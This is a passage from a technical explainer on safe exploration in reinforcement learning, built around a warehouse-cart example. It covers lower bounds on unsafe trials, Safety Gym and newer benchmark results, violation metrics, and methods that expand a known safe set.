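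The impossibility arises because the learner must be safe in every round. If the total violation only has to grow more slowly than T, the learner can choose freely among all actions that its data have not yet ruled out, and each violation helps to rule out more of them. For linear constraints, including the example with the zero vector, the total violation grows roughly like √T, and the regret is no worse than if the learner only had to find the best of the remaining actions. Where safe actions carry some information about their neighbours, a learner can instead expand its safe set step by step.

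### How many trials it takes

The two-worlds proof shows that a learner may have to try fast driving, but one trip gives little evidence about whether the speed is acceptable. A safe trip is weak evidence because 80% of fast trips go well even in the harmful world. If the owner tolerates some risk, a single crash doesn't prove that the speed is too dangerous.

Suppose the owner judges each speed separately and tolerates a crash probability of 0.02. For a speed that really crashes with probability q, each trip adds on average

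D = q log(q/0.02) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.98)

to the evidence against the hypothesis that the speed is tolerable. (This is the KL divergence between the two crash probabilities, with natural logarithms.) After n trips, the chance that a tolerable speed would have produced such a bad record is roughly e^(−nD). Wrongly abandoning a tolerable speed costs something on every remaining trip, so the loss is proportional to T. To stop the expected loss from growing with T, the learner needs e^(−nD) to be about 1/T, and therefore

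n ≈ (log T)/D

With T = 10,000, the numbers for the cart are as follows.

| Speed | Crash probability | D | Trips needed | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.298 | 31 | 6 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.0163 | 566 | 28 |

The less dangerous speed causes more crashes before the learner can reject it, because each trip provides less evidence. Rejecting a speed with a crash probability of 0.021, barely over the limit, would take more than 350,000 trips, far more than the cart will ever make. But each of those trips adds very little risk beyond what the owner accepts.

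*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves that this rate is unavoidable for a wide class of algorithms, those that rarely choose a wrong action in any possible instance of the problem (formally, the number of wrong choices grows more slowly than any power of T). The proof also compares two worlds. They differ only in a single action, which is unsafe in the first world but just safe enough in the second to be the best choice. If the unsafe action earns more than the best safe one, as medium and fast do, an algorithm needs at least (log T)/D trials of it to tell the two worlds apart, in the limit of large T.

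Their algorithm achieves this rate. It keeps an optimistic estimate of each action's reward and risk. It drops an action only when even the optimistic risk is above the limit, then picks the most promising of the rest. In a simulation with four actions and 50,000 rounds, it took the unsafe action about 550 times. Two earlier methods, which limit risk only on average and search over all mixtures of actions, took it at least 8,000 times. If an unsafe action also earns less than the best safe one, its low reward is further evidence against it, so the learner may be able to stop taking it sooner.

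The number of trials grows with T only because the learner must be nearly certain before it permanently discards an action. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) relaxes this requirement. Its algorithm allows some probability of discarding a safe action, which lets it detect every unsafe one in a finite expected number of rounds. With a 1% chance of discarding a tolerable speed, the same approximation gives log(100)/D, which is about 15 fast trips or 280 at medium speed, however long the cart stays in service. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends the idea from bandits to tasks with states, also with a finite expected number of steps.

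### Which unsafe actions matter

Those counts apply to each action separately. A robot that chooses among thousands of motor settings in thousands of situations could never test every dangerous combination, and it may not need to. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) identifies the mistakes about safety that would change the robot's behaviour.

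The argument starts with a fixed controller that requests an action in every state, and a safety constraint that can override it. The robot must never enter certain states, called failures. An action is viable if the robot can still avoid failure forever after taking it. When the constraint forbids the requested action, the robot takes the nearest one that the constraint allows. Ideally the constraint would allow exactly the viable actions, but the learner has only an estimate of which actions are viable.

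Suppose the cart can safely do up to 1.5 metres per second in one aisle, and the controller requests 2.0. With a perfect constraint the cart would do 1.5, which is 0.5 away from the request. If the estimated constraint wrongly allowed 1.8, the cart would choose 1.8 and crash. If it wrongly allowed 3.0, the cart would still do 1.5, because that is closer to the request. Only unsafe speeds between 1.5 and 2.5 matter here. In an aisle where the controller requests 1.0, no unsafe speed matters, because the request is already safe.

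Massiani and colleagues call these actions the critical set. In states from which the robot can still avoid failure, it contains the non-viable actions that are at least as close to the request as the nearest viable one. They prove that a constraint which allows the best viable actions leads to exactly the right behaviour if and only if it excludes the whole critical set.

The proof has two cases. If the constraint allows a critical action, the robot may take it, because it is at least as close to the request as the best viable action. If the constraint excludes all critical actions, the best viable action is available, so the robot's choice must be at least as close to the request as that action. Any such choice is either viable or critical, and critical actions are excluded, so the choice is viable.

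They tested the idea on a simulated hovering vehicle with one state variable and one control, using a simple linear controller and a cautious initial constraint. In 20 episodes of at most ten steps, the learner collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last in episode 15. The final constraint underestimated the set of viable actions by 43%, but the resulting actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the control range on average and 10% at most. The learned policy was safe from nearly every state in which safety was possible. When the researchers used a controller that requested actions at random, every non-viable action became critical. The learner then had to map almost the whole boundary, and after 197 samples it underestimated the viable set by only 9%.

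The theorem specifies what the constraint must exclude, not what the learner must try. In this experiment, the learner could exclude many actions it had never tried because it used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby states and actions have similar outcomes. The premise that trying one action gives no information about others therefore didn't hold. If the learner had kept a separate record for each action, it would have had to try every critical action that its initial constraint allowed.

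The critical set also helps less when the learner is trying to maximise reward. The researchers measure closeness to a requested action but allow other criteria. If the robot ranked actions by reward, the critical set would contain every unsafe action that earns at least as much as the best safe one. For the cart, both medium and fast would qualify. The learner could skip an unsafe speed with a low reward, provided that it already knew the reward. The remaining unsafe actions have high rewards, so a learner that follows its current best guess will choose them right away.

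Another limitation is that the controller must stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes throughout training, and the critical set changes with it. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge this but leave open how much sampling a changing policy would need.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The hovering vehicle could fail four times because the simulation restarted after each failure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that gets no restart.

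The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 from an environment whose responses can depend on the entire history of their interaction. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and rescaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has value 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of its policy approaches with probability 1 the best value still attainable.

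The word "still" makes this a lenient standard. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal because even the best policy from there does equally badly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) raises the same objection to guarantees that measure performance only from the present onwards. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that has already entered Hell would satisfy such a guarantee.

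Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an agent that meets this standard will eventually either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. For example, a cart bolted to the floor can no longer drive off the loading dock, but it also can't do most other things. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. Without it, an agent could already be getting nearly maximal reward forever and would have no reason to keep exploring.

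The main step in the proof is a lemma that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it keeps coming across a lever and has pulled it n times with bad results. There is another computable environment that fits everything the agent has seen, but in which the next pull leads to maximal reward forever. If the agent never pulled the lever again, it would fall short of the best attainable value in that environment on every later encounter, and so would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to pull the lever again, and the same reasoning applies after every further pull.

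This is the two-worlds argument repeated indefinitely. If each pull destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n pulls is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 pulls and 0.7% after 5,000, and it tends to zero as n grows.

A similar result holds for a weaker standard that requires optimality only on average over time. Meeting this standard guarantees that either the event happens or opportunities for it stop occurring regularly. Cohen and colleagues consider three agents the most interesting examples of asymptotic optimality. All three explore enough to get themselves destroyed or incapacitated, whether or not No Heaven holds.

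The theorem doesn't show how soon this happens, and it depends on a demanding version of the refusal to give up, in which the agent has to do well in every computable environment, including ones nobody would take seriously. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

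An agent that weighs environments by their probability can stop exploring, as the child did. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but with prior probability one half it always earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start and keeping to it if it earns 1 has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and earns 0, the probability that the action will never earn anything rises to about 99%. One more attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. The agent forgoes reward if the second action starts to earn 1 at step 150, but it has judged this too unlikely to justify another attempt.

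Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out irreversible harm by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then recoverable, and the agent loses only time by exploring. Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms built on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false, because they don't account for irreversible failure.

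### Getting the information another way

A crash is useful to the learner only for the information it provides. If the learner can get that information another way, it can skip the exploration and avoid the resulting losses. Before the first fast trip, a single reliable message identifying which of the two worlds the cart is in would remove the dilemma.

Less reliable information removes part of it. Suppose an inspector examines the cart beforehand and reports "harmful" or "harmless", but is wrong 5% of the time in either world. An owner who follows the report takes an unsafe action in the harmful world with probability 0.05. In the harmless world, the owner expects to forgo 5% of 2T, or 100 over 1,000 trips. Without an inspector, an owner who accepted the same 5% risk would expect to forgo at least 1,900.

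To generalise the proof, let v be the total variation distance between what the learner observes in the two worlds before its first fast trip. This is the largest difference in the probability of any event, so v is 0 if the observations are equally likely in both worlds and 1 if they always reveal which world it is. The probabilities of ever going fast in the two worlds can then differ by at most v. A learner that keeps the risk of an unsafe action at or below δ in the harmful world therefore forgoes at least

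2T(1 − δ − v)

in the harmless world, whenever this is positive. The inspector's v is 0.9, which gives the 100 again. Floor plans, sensor readings on slow trips and warnings from a supervisor can all increase v. The value has to come from evidence that really differs between the worlds, so a confident guess adds nothing.

Exploration can happen within a run or across runs, and other sources of information can replace either kind. Within a run, the cart might brake gently at the start of a trip to test the floor, then choose its speed accordingly. This can improve the trip overall, so ordinary training may produce the test without special encouragement. Across runs, a training algorithm makes the cart go fast on trip 200 to improve the policy for trip 300. This doesn't improve trip 200, so designers have to build the exploration in, for instance by adding random actions.

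With random exploration, an engineer can bound the expected frequency of harm without knowing what the learner will discover, as with the cart's 2% of trial trips. The bound doesn't cover severity, though, and even one crash may be unacceptable if it destroys the cart. When the policy itself learns where to gather information, the engineer loses even this bound, because exploration is no longer a separate process with a fixed frequency.

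An agent can also leave exploration to someone who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that asks a mentor to act in its place when it expects to learn enough from the result, and they prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also relies on a mentor, and acknowledges that without one its method would face the Heaven or Hell problem, as any other method would. The mentor must also have learned about the dangers somehow, perhaps from physics or a warning sign, or perhaps from an earlier crash.

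## What the unsafe trials cost

If no inspector, mentor or floor plan supplies the missing information, the learner has to get it from crashes. The number of crashes needed depends on the algorithm and the precision required. Researchers disagree about how to add up the harm.

### Counting the harm

The simplest measure is the number of failures. In the Lagrangian example, the cart crashed 177 times before its penalty reached the right level. Cumulative violation counts only the harm beyond the limit, which was about 121 crashes. The cost rate, which Ray and colleagues recommend, divides the total cost of training by its length:

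ρ_c = (sum of all costs) / (number of steps)

For the cart, that is 177 crashes in 2,820 trips, or 0.063.

The number of failures grows with the length of training, so it is a poor way to compare runs of different lengths. The cost rate corrects for length, but a long run can dilute early harm. If the cart made another 100,000 trips at the permitted crash rate, its cost rate would fall to 0.021. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They still prefer the cost rate to measures that count only cost above the limit, because those measures ignore harm within the limit.

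Cumulative violation comes in two versions. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use the net excess over all K training episodes:

net violation = max(0, Σ_k (J_c(π_k) − d))

With this formula, safe episodes offset unsafe ones. A stricter version adds up only the excesses above the limit. Once the cart alternates between three slow batches and two medium ones, it crashes six times per cycle, which is exactly the limit. The net violation then stops growing, but the stricter version grows by 3.6 crashes per cycle until training ends.

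These measures capture severity only if the cost signal does. In Safety Gym, a step costs 1 whether the robot nudges a vase or hits a moving obstacle. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, use duration as a stand-in for severity. In each batch of trajectories, they find the longest unbroken series of costly steps as a fraction of the trajectory's length, then average that fraction over the worst 10% of batches.

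In one of the small navigation tasks, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training the duration measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. In its worst batches, WCSAC's agent stayed in the forbidden zone for about half an episode without a break. The real difference may be larger, because CPO's batches contained ten trajectories and WCSAC's only one, and the longest violation in ten trajectories tends to be longer than in one.

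The duration measure can also mislead. A Lagrangian method scored 0.19 on the same task, slightly better than CPO, because its agent took the shortest route through the forbidden zone. Its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the duration measure alongside the cost curve.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues published Safety Gym in 2019 to give researchers a common set of tasks. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots (a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

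An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the researchers set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode, or a cost rate of 0.025. They trained the point and the car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds each. A 10-million-step run that just meets the limit on average therefore contains 250,000 unsafe steps, and a Doggo run contains 2.5 million. These steps are not all separate accidents, since a robot that stays in a danger zone for 25 steps reaches the episode's limit in one visit.

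The table gives averages over all 18 environments. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and the other results are percentages of PPO's. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is an older, related algorithm. Return is the final policy's total reward per episode, and violation is how far its cost exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
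|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |

The Lagrangian methods took unsafe steps about a quarter as often as PPO during training and nearly met the limit by the end, but they lost two thirds to three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but stayed above the limit. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so by their rule CPO did worst of the three constrained methods.

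Doggo had the worst trade-off between return and safety. Its return was 0% of PPO's with PPO-Lagrangian and 5% with TRPO-Lagrangian, although unconstrained PPO had taught it to walk. The cost rates were still 22% and 28% of PPO's, so the robots had many unsafe interactions and learned almost nothing useful from them.

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) described the goal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. But according to the paper, model-free methods without stored experience have to keep having accidents. Sootla and colleagues consider it next to impossible for any model-free learner to avoid violations completely, and think the realistic aim is to have as few as possible.

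### Results on newer benchmarks

Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and algorithms. Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms on three of its tasks for 10 million steps, again with a limit of 25 and three seeds. The table shows a task where the point robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The last three methods are based on SAC (soft actor-critic), which reuses stored experience. The total cost is the cost rate times the number of steps, so it is only as precise as the rounded rates.

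| Algorithm | Cost rate | Total cost in training | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 500,000 | −1.6 | 27 |
| CPO | 0.01 | 100,000 | −0.4 | 43 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 600,000 | 25.7 | 57 |
| SAC with log barrier | 0.06 | 600,000 | 26.4 | 65 |
| WCSAC | 0.16 | 1,600,000 | −5.1 | 42 |

No final policy met the cost limit, so stored experience was evidently not enough to keep costs low. The two methods that learned to reach goals ended with more than twice the permitted cost, and the other three made no progress on the task.

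CPO had the lowest cost rate on all three tasks, but in Ray and colleagues' experiments its rate was more than twice that of the Lagrangian methods. Rankings like these seem to depend heavily on implementation and tuning. The final costs are also uncertain because they come from only ten test episodes. For CPO, the worse half of those episodes had an average cost of 85, which means the better half had no cost.

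More recent experiments are larger. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that runs entirely on graphics processors and allows training up to 200 times faster than comparable older ones. It compares seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks, with 500 million steps per run and ten seeds. No method was best throughout, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remains largely unsolved. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, a run exactly at the cost limit of 25 per episode would accumulate a total cost of 12.5 million.

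That number matters little in a simulator, and researchers often judge only the result of training. Tomilin and colleagues base their main comparison on the final policy and report training violations in an appendix. *SGPC* (2026) tests its method under limits of 25, 15 and 5 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using 500 episodes recorded after training. Such a test can show that a method copes with stricter limits, but the harm done during training has to be measured separately.

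Some tasks are still hard even when only the final policy is judged. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that every algorithm it tried struggled when a car had to press buttons among moving obstacles. Its own method had a reported cost of 70 per episode (standard deviation 73), nearly three times the usual limit of 25, although this method has to infer the constraint from demonstrations.

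### The price of precision

Part of the harm comes from measurement itself. Suppose the owner wants to know the crash probability p of a speed to within a margin m, with 95% confidence. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), to each side of the estimate, so the number of trips is

N = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

and the expected number of crashes is pN. For the fast speed, with p = 0.20 and m = 0.05, this gives 246 trips and 49 crashes.

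| Speed | Margin | Trips | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.05 | 246 | 49 |
| Fast | 0.01 | 6,147 | 1,229 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 1,825 | 91 |

A margin one fifth as wide takes 25 times as many crashes. At the same margin, measuring the more dangerous speed causes many more crashes, because it takes more trips and a larger share of them end in a crash.

The owner rarely needs such a precise estimate for a bad option, though. Rejecting the fast speed as too dangerous took about 31 trips and 6 crashes in the earlier calculation, compared with the 49 crashes needed here. A learner that stops once it has enough evidence to decide can avoid most of the harm.

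Methods that discard each batch after one update need new unsafe trials for every update. In Safety Gym, training the point and car robots used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, per update. At the safety limit, each batch contains 750 unsafe steps, and a full run needs about 333 batches.

### When harm is rare

For very rare harm, the main expense is the number of trips. Suppose the owner wants to show that the cart crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000, and it has not crashed so far. If the true crash probability were p, the chance of N trips without a crash would be (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

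N ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p = 1/10,000, the owner needs 30,000 trips without a crash.

A cart that meets the standard can easily fail this test. If its true crash rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a crash. After a single crash, the owner would need about 47,000 trips in total to reach the same confidence.

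Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

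Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. At the death rate of human drivers, about 96 people would die over that distance.

These calculations assume that the policy stays the same throughout the test. A cart that updates its policy every 60 trips never completes 30,000 trips with one version. To use the earlier trips as evidence, the owner would need a reason to believe that the new policy is at least as safe as the old ones.

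### Forgetting old crashes

The calculations so far assume that the learner keeps what it has learned. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that agents using neural networks can forget a danger and run into it again. Their experiments use a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the total future reward of each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and the network trains on samples from a store of recent experience.

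The agent forgets a danger because it has learned to avoid it. New experience no longer includes the danger, and the old records eventually drop out of the store. If a cart remembered only its last 10,000 trips, then 10,000 slow trips would erase every record of a fast crash. Keeping all the records helps only partly, because the crashes become an ever smaller share of the training data. Meanwhile, training on other states keeps changing the shared weights, so the network may start to predict high rewards for the dangerous action again. A learner that kept a separate crash count for each speed would not have this problem.

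Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, so the best place to stand is near the top, on the right, but going past either edge ends the game. A good policy moves right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly learned such a policy, but after further training it always moved right, and the player fell off. A DQN trained to balance a pole on a moving cart also kept failing, at a constant rate.

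Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and never discards the dangerous ones. Its prediction F, multiplied by a weight λ (separate from the Lagrangian penalty), lowers the DQN's training target:

target = r + max_a Q(s′, a) − λF(s′)

where s′ is the next state. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Simply training the DQN more often on stored catastrophes did not help.

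The warning also has to come early enough. In the pole-balancing task, a fear model that looked only five steps ahead failed in some runs because the agent often couldn't save the pole in the time left. The researchers used 20 steps instead. On the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost. On Seaquest, the score rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

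Lipton and colleagues prove that a perfect fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger zone and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The Adventure Seeker experiment used λ = 40, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 2.5%. The best policy may well be in a danger zone more often than that, since the reward is highest near the edge.

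A fear model can prevent repeated catastrophes, but it must first be trained on some catastrophes. The designer must also be able to recognise a catastrophe after it happens.

### Underestimating the cost

A learner can also repeat a dangerous action because its cost network predicts too little harm. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that this is a main cause of violations during training.

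The bias arises when the learner picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.02, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.01, with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.03 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.01 otherwise, so it averages 0.015. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.01. It is too low on average even though each individual estimate is unbiased. If the learner then uses it as a training target for the preceding state, the error spreads to earlier states.

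To check for this bias, Gao and colleagues compared the costs predicted by the cost networks in CPO and PID Lagrangian with the same policy's average cost over 1,000 episodes. In several environments, both methods consistently underestimated the cost. Outside a simulator, the check itself would require many unsafe steps, because 1,000 episodes at Safety Gym's limit contain 25,000 of them.

Taking a minimum explains the bias best in Q-learning, because the update itself takes a minimum. CPO fits its cost network to recorded costs, so some of its error may come from something else, for example predictions that start near zero and take time to rise.

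MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation) stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. When the agent enters a new state, MICE compares it with the ten most similar stored states and adds an extra cost that grows with the similarity. It reduces the weight of this extra cost when its cost predictions become too high, so that the agent doesn't become permanently overcautious.

MICE was tested on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using 10 million steps and six seeds. It had fewer violations than four earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, it had no violations during training. However, a violation here means an average cost above 25 per episode, so a run without violations can still contain many unsafe steps.

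Any extra cost makes an agent more cautious, so these results alone would not show that the improvement came from correcting the bias. Gao and colleagues therefore tried adding the same constant to the predicted cost everywhere. This lowered the rewards, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising the predicted cost near known dangers worked better than raising it uniformly.

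MICE still has to visit unsafe states before it can store them. It keeps the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, so a long safe period might leave its memory nearly empty, which would bring back the problem that Lipton and colleagues described. For tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe states is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.

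### Bounds on samples

Theorists usually measure the difficulty of learning by its sample complexity, the number of samples a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, give safety as a reason to keep this number low, since learners violate constraints while they collect samples. For tasks with S states, A actions, N constraints and episodes of H steps, their first algorithm needs at most

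(256/ε²) × S²AH³ × log(12(N + 2)SAH/δ)

samples to get within ε of the best reward and of every limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. Extra constraints add little, because N appears only inside the logarithm.

The formula does not account for how harmful the samples are, and the algorithm tries every action in every state equally often. For the cart, this is the owner's earlier test of 100 trips at each speed, with 25 expected crashes. If fast driving crashed every time, the expected number of crashes would rise to 105, but the bound would stay the same. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues concede that some combinations of state and action may be too unsafe to sample often, and they offer a second algorithm that collects its data by running policies.

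Liu and colleagues also study learners that collect data by running policies. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible rate for tasks without any constraint. If the final policy must meet the limit exactly, the number becomes

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

where ζ is the distance between the limit and the cost of the safest policy.

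The extra factor H²/ζ² comes roughly from correcting a policy that slightly exceeds the limit. If the excess is v, using the safest policy in a fraction v/ζ of episodes removes it but can lower the expected reward by up to Hv/ζ. To keep this loss below ε, the learner has to reduce v to εζ/H, and substituting this value for ε in the first bound gives the second. For the cart, H is 1 and ζ is 0.02, so the factor is 2,500.

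"Zero violation" in this result describes only the policy the algorithm returns. During training, the algorithm lowers its estimate of each action's cost to allow for uncertainty, and it lowers the estimate most for actions it has rarely tried. It therefore tends to treat unfamiliar actions as safer than its unadjusted estimates indicate, which encourages it to try them.

Stricter limits make learning harder. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed must grow in proportion to 1/ζ², even if the learner can sample any action in any state. If the cart's owner halved the limit to 0.01, ζ would also halve, and the bound would rise fourfold. A cart that needed all those trips and crashed at exactly the permitted rate would crash twice as many times in total, even though its crash rate per trip had halved.

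## Expanding outward from what is known to be safe

The learners in these bounds may exceed the limit while they look for a good policy. To stay within it from the first trip, a learner has to start from a policy already known to be safe. It then needs a way to try new actions. If the limit applies to the average, it can try unknown actions rarely enough that even the worst outcomes would keep the average within the limit. If unsafe actions are banned outright, it has to infer from safe actions which untried ones are also safe. It can do this only where the third premise of the argument is false and tried actions do give information about untried ones.

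### Rationing trials under an average limit

An owner can limit risk by letting the cart try an unknown speed on only 2% of its trips. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) builds an algorithm on this idea for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The learner starts with a known policy whose expected cost c_0 is strictly below the limit d. It estimates the cost of each action from its data and adds a margin for uncertainty, proportional to 1/√n after n trials. It also adds a margin to each estimated reward. In each episode, it runs the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is within the limit. The reward margin encourages the learner to try unfamiliar actions, and the cost margin limits how often it can do so.

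For the cart, let u be the highest crash probability that a speed could have, given the data so far. If slow driving never crashes, the cart can use another speed on a share 0.02/u of its trips. An untried speed has u = 1, so the cart can use it on 2% of trips. As the cart makes more trips at the fast speed, u for that speed falls towards 0.20 and the share rises towards 10%.

At a constant 2%, the cart needs 12,300 trips to make the 246 fast ones required to measure the crash probability to within 0.05. Those fast trips still cause about 49 crashes, though the limit would have allowed 246 over all 12,300 trips. If the share grows with the evidence, the measurement takes only about 3,700 trips (using the same rough 95% intervals as before), but the expected number of crashes is still 49, because rationing only spreads them out.

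Both schedules nevertheless have "zero violation" as Liu, Zhou and colleagues define it, meaning that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs has an expected cost of at most d. Wagner and colleagues note that the amount of violation needed for learning varies greatly between tasks, from around 17 per episode in the hardest navigation environments to well below 1 in tasks with a speed limit. A designer therefore can't use the same allowance for every task.

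The known policy also uses up part of the allowance. If slow driving had a crash probability of 0.01, an untried speed could be used on only about 1% of the trips. This is why the bound on lost reward contains the factor 1/(d − c_0).

The margins can also make the learner extremely cautious. It runs only the known policy until that policy's adjusted cost falls below the midpoint between c_0 and d (0.01 for the cart). With a million trips planned and a 1% chance of failure allowed, the published formulas require about 890,000 slow trips before the cart tries anything else. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented the algorithm and found that it chose the known policy for long stretches, and the lost reward kept growing almost as fast as if it had learned nothing.

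Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimism about cost but adds a further kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable dynamics model that fits the data. To remain safe, it adds a penalty to the estimated cost for uncertainty about where an action leads. This penalty is multiplied by the number of steps in an episode, because one unexpected outcome could add cost at every later step. Bura and colleagues prove a bound on lost reward that is smaller by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states, and report much better results in simulations.

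A learner that knows no safe policy can't give the same guarantee. Liu, Zhou and colleagues present a second algorithm for this case, which only needs to know that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is. The algorithm keeps the net violation below a constant, no matter how long training lasts.

Rationing works because slow trips offset fast ones in the average. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) considers a limit on the expected cost of each step, where this offsetting is impossible. If the cart had a limit of 0.02 per step, every fast trip would exceed it by 0.18, however rare fast trips were. The paper allows such excesses during exploration and bounds their sum. A learner that must never exceed the limit has to know that an action is acceptable before taking it.

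### Inferring safety from nearby actions

Suppose the cart's three speeds give way to a dial that runs continuously from 0 to 10, and a sensor measures how far the load leans in a turn. A lean of 1 means that the load tips over, and the owner bans anything above 0.5. The owner knows that setting 2 is safe, and that the lean changes by at most 0.1 per unit of speed. If g(v) is the lean at setting v, this means

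|g(v) − g(w)| ≤ L|v − w|, with L = 0.1

for any two settings v and w. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant.

At setting 2, the sensor reads 0.10 ± 0.05, so the true lean is at most 0.15. At a higher setting v, the lean is at most 0.15 + 0.1(v − 2), which stays within 0.5 as long as v ≤ 5.5. The cart can therefore drive at 5.5 for the first time without risk. If the reading there is 0.30 ± 0.05, the same calculation extends the safe range to 7. The table continues with plausible readings.

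| Setting tried | Reading (± 0.05) | Highest possible lean | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 7.0 |
| 7.0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 7.6 |

The steps get shorter as the lean approaches the limit, and they stop when the reading reaches 0.45. To go further, the cart has to repeat measurements. Averaging four independent readings halves the margin of error, so an average of 0.45 at 7.6 would extend the range to 7.85.

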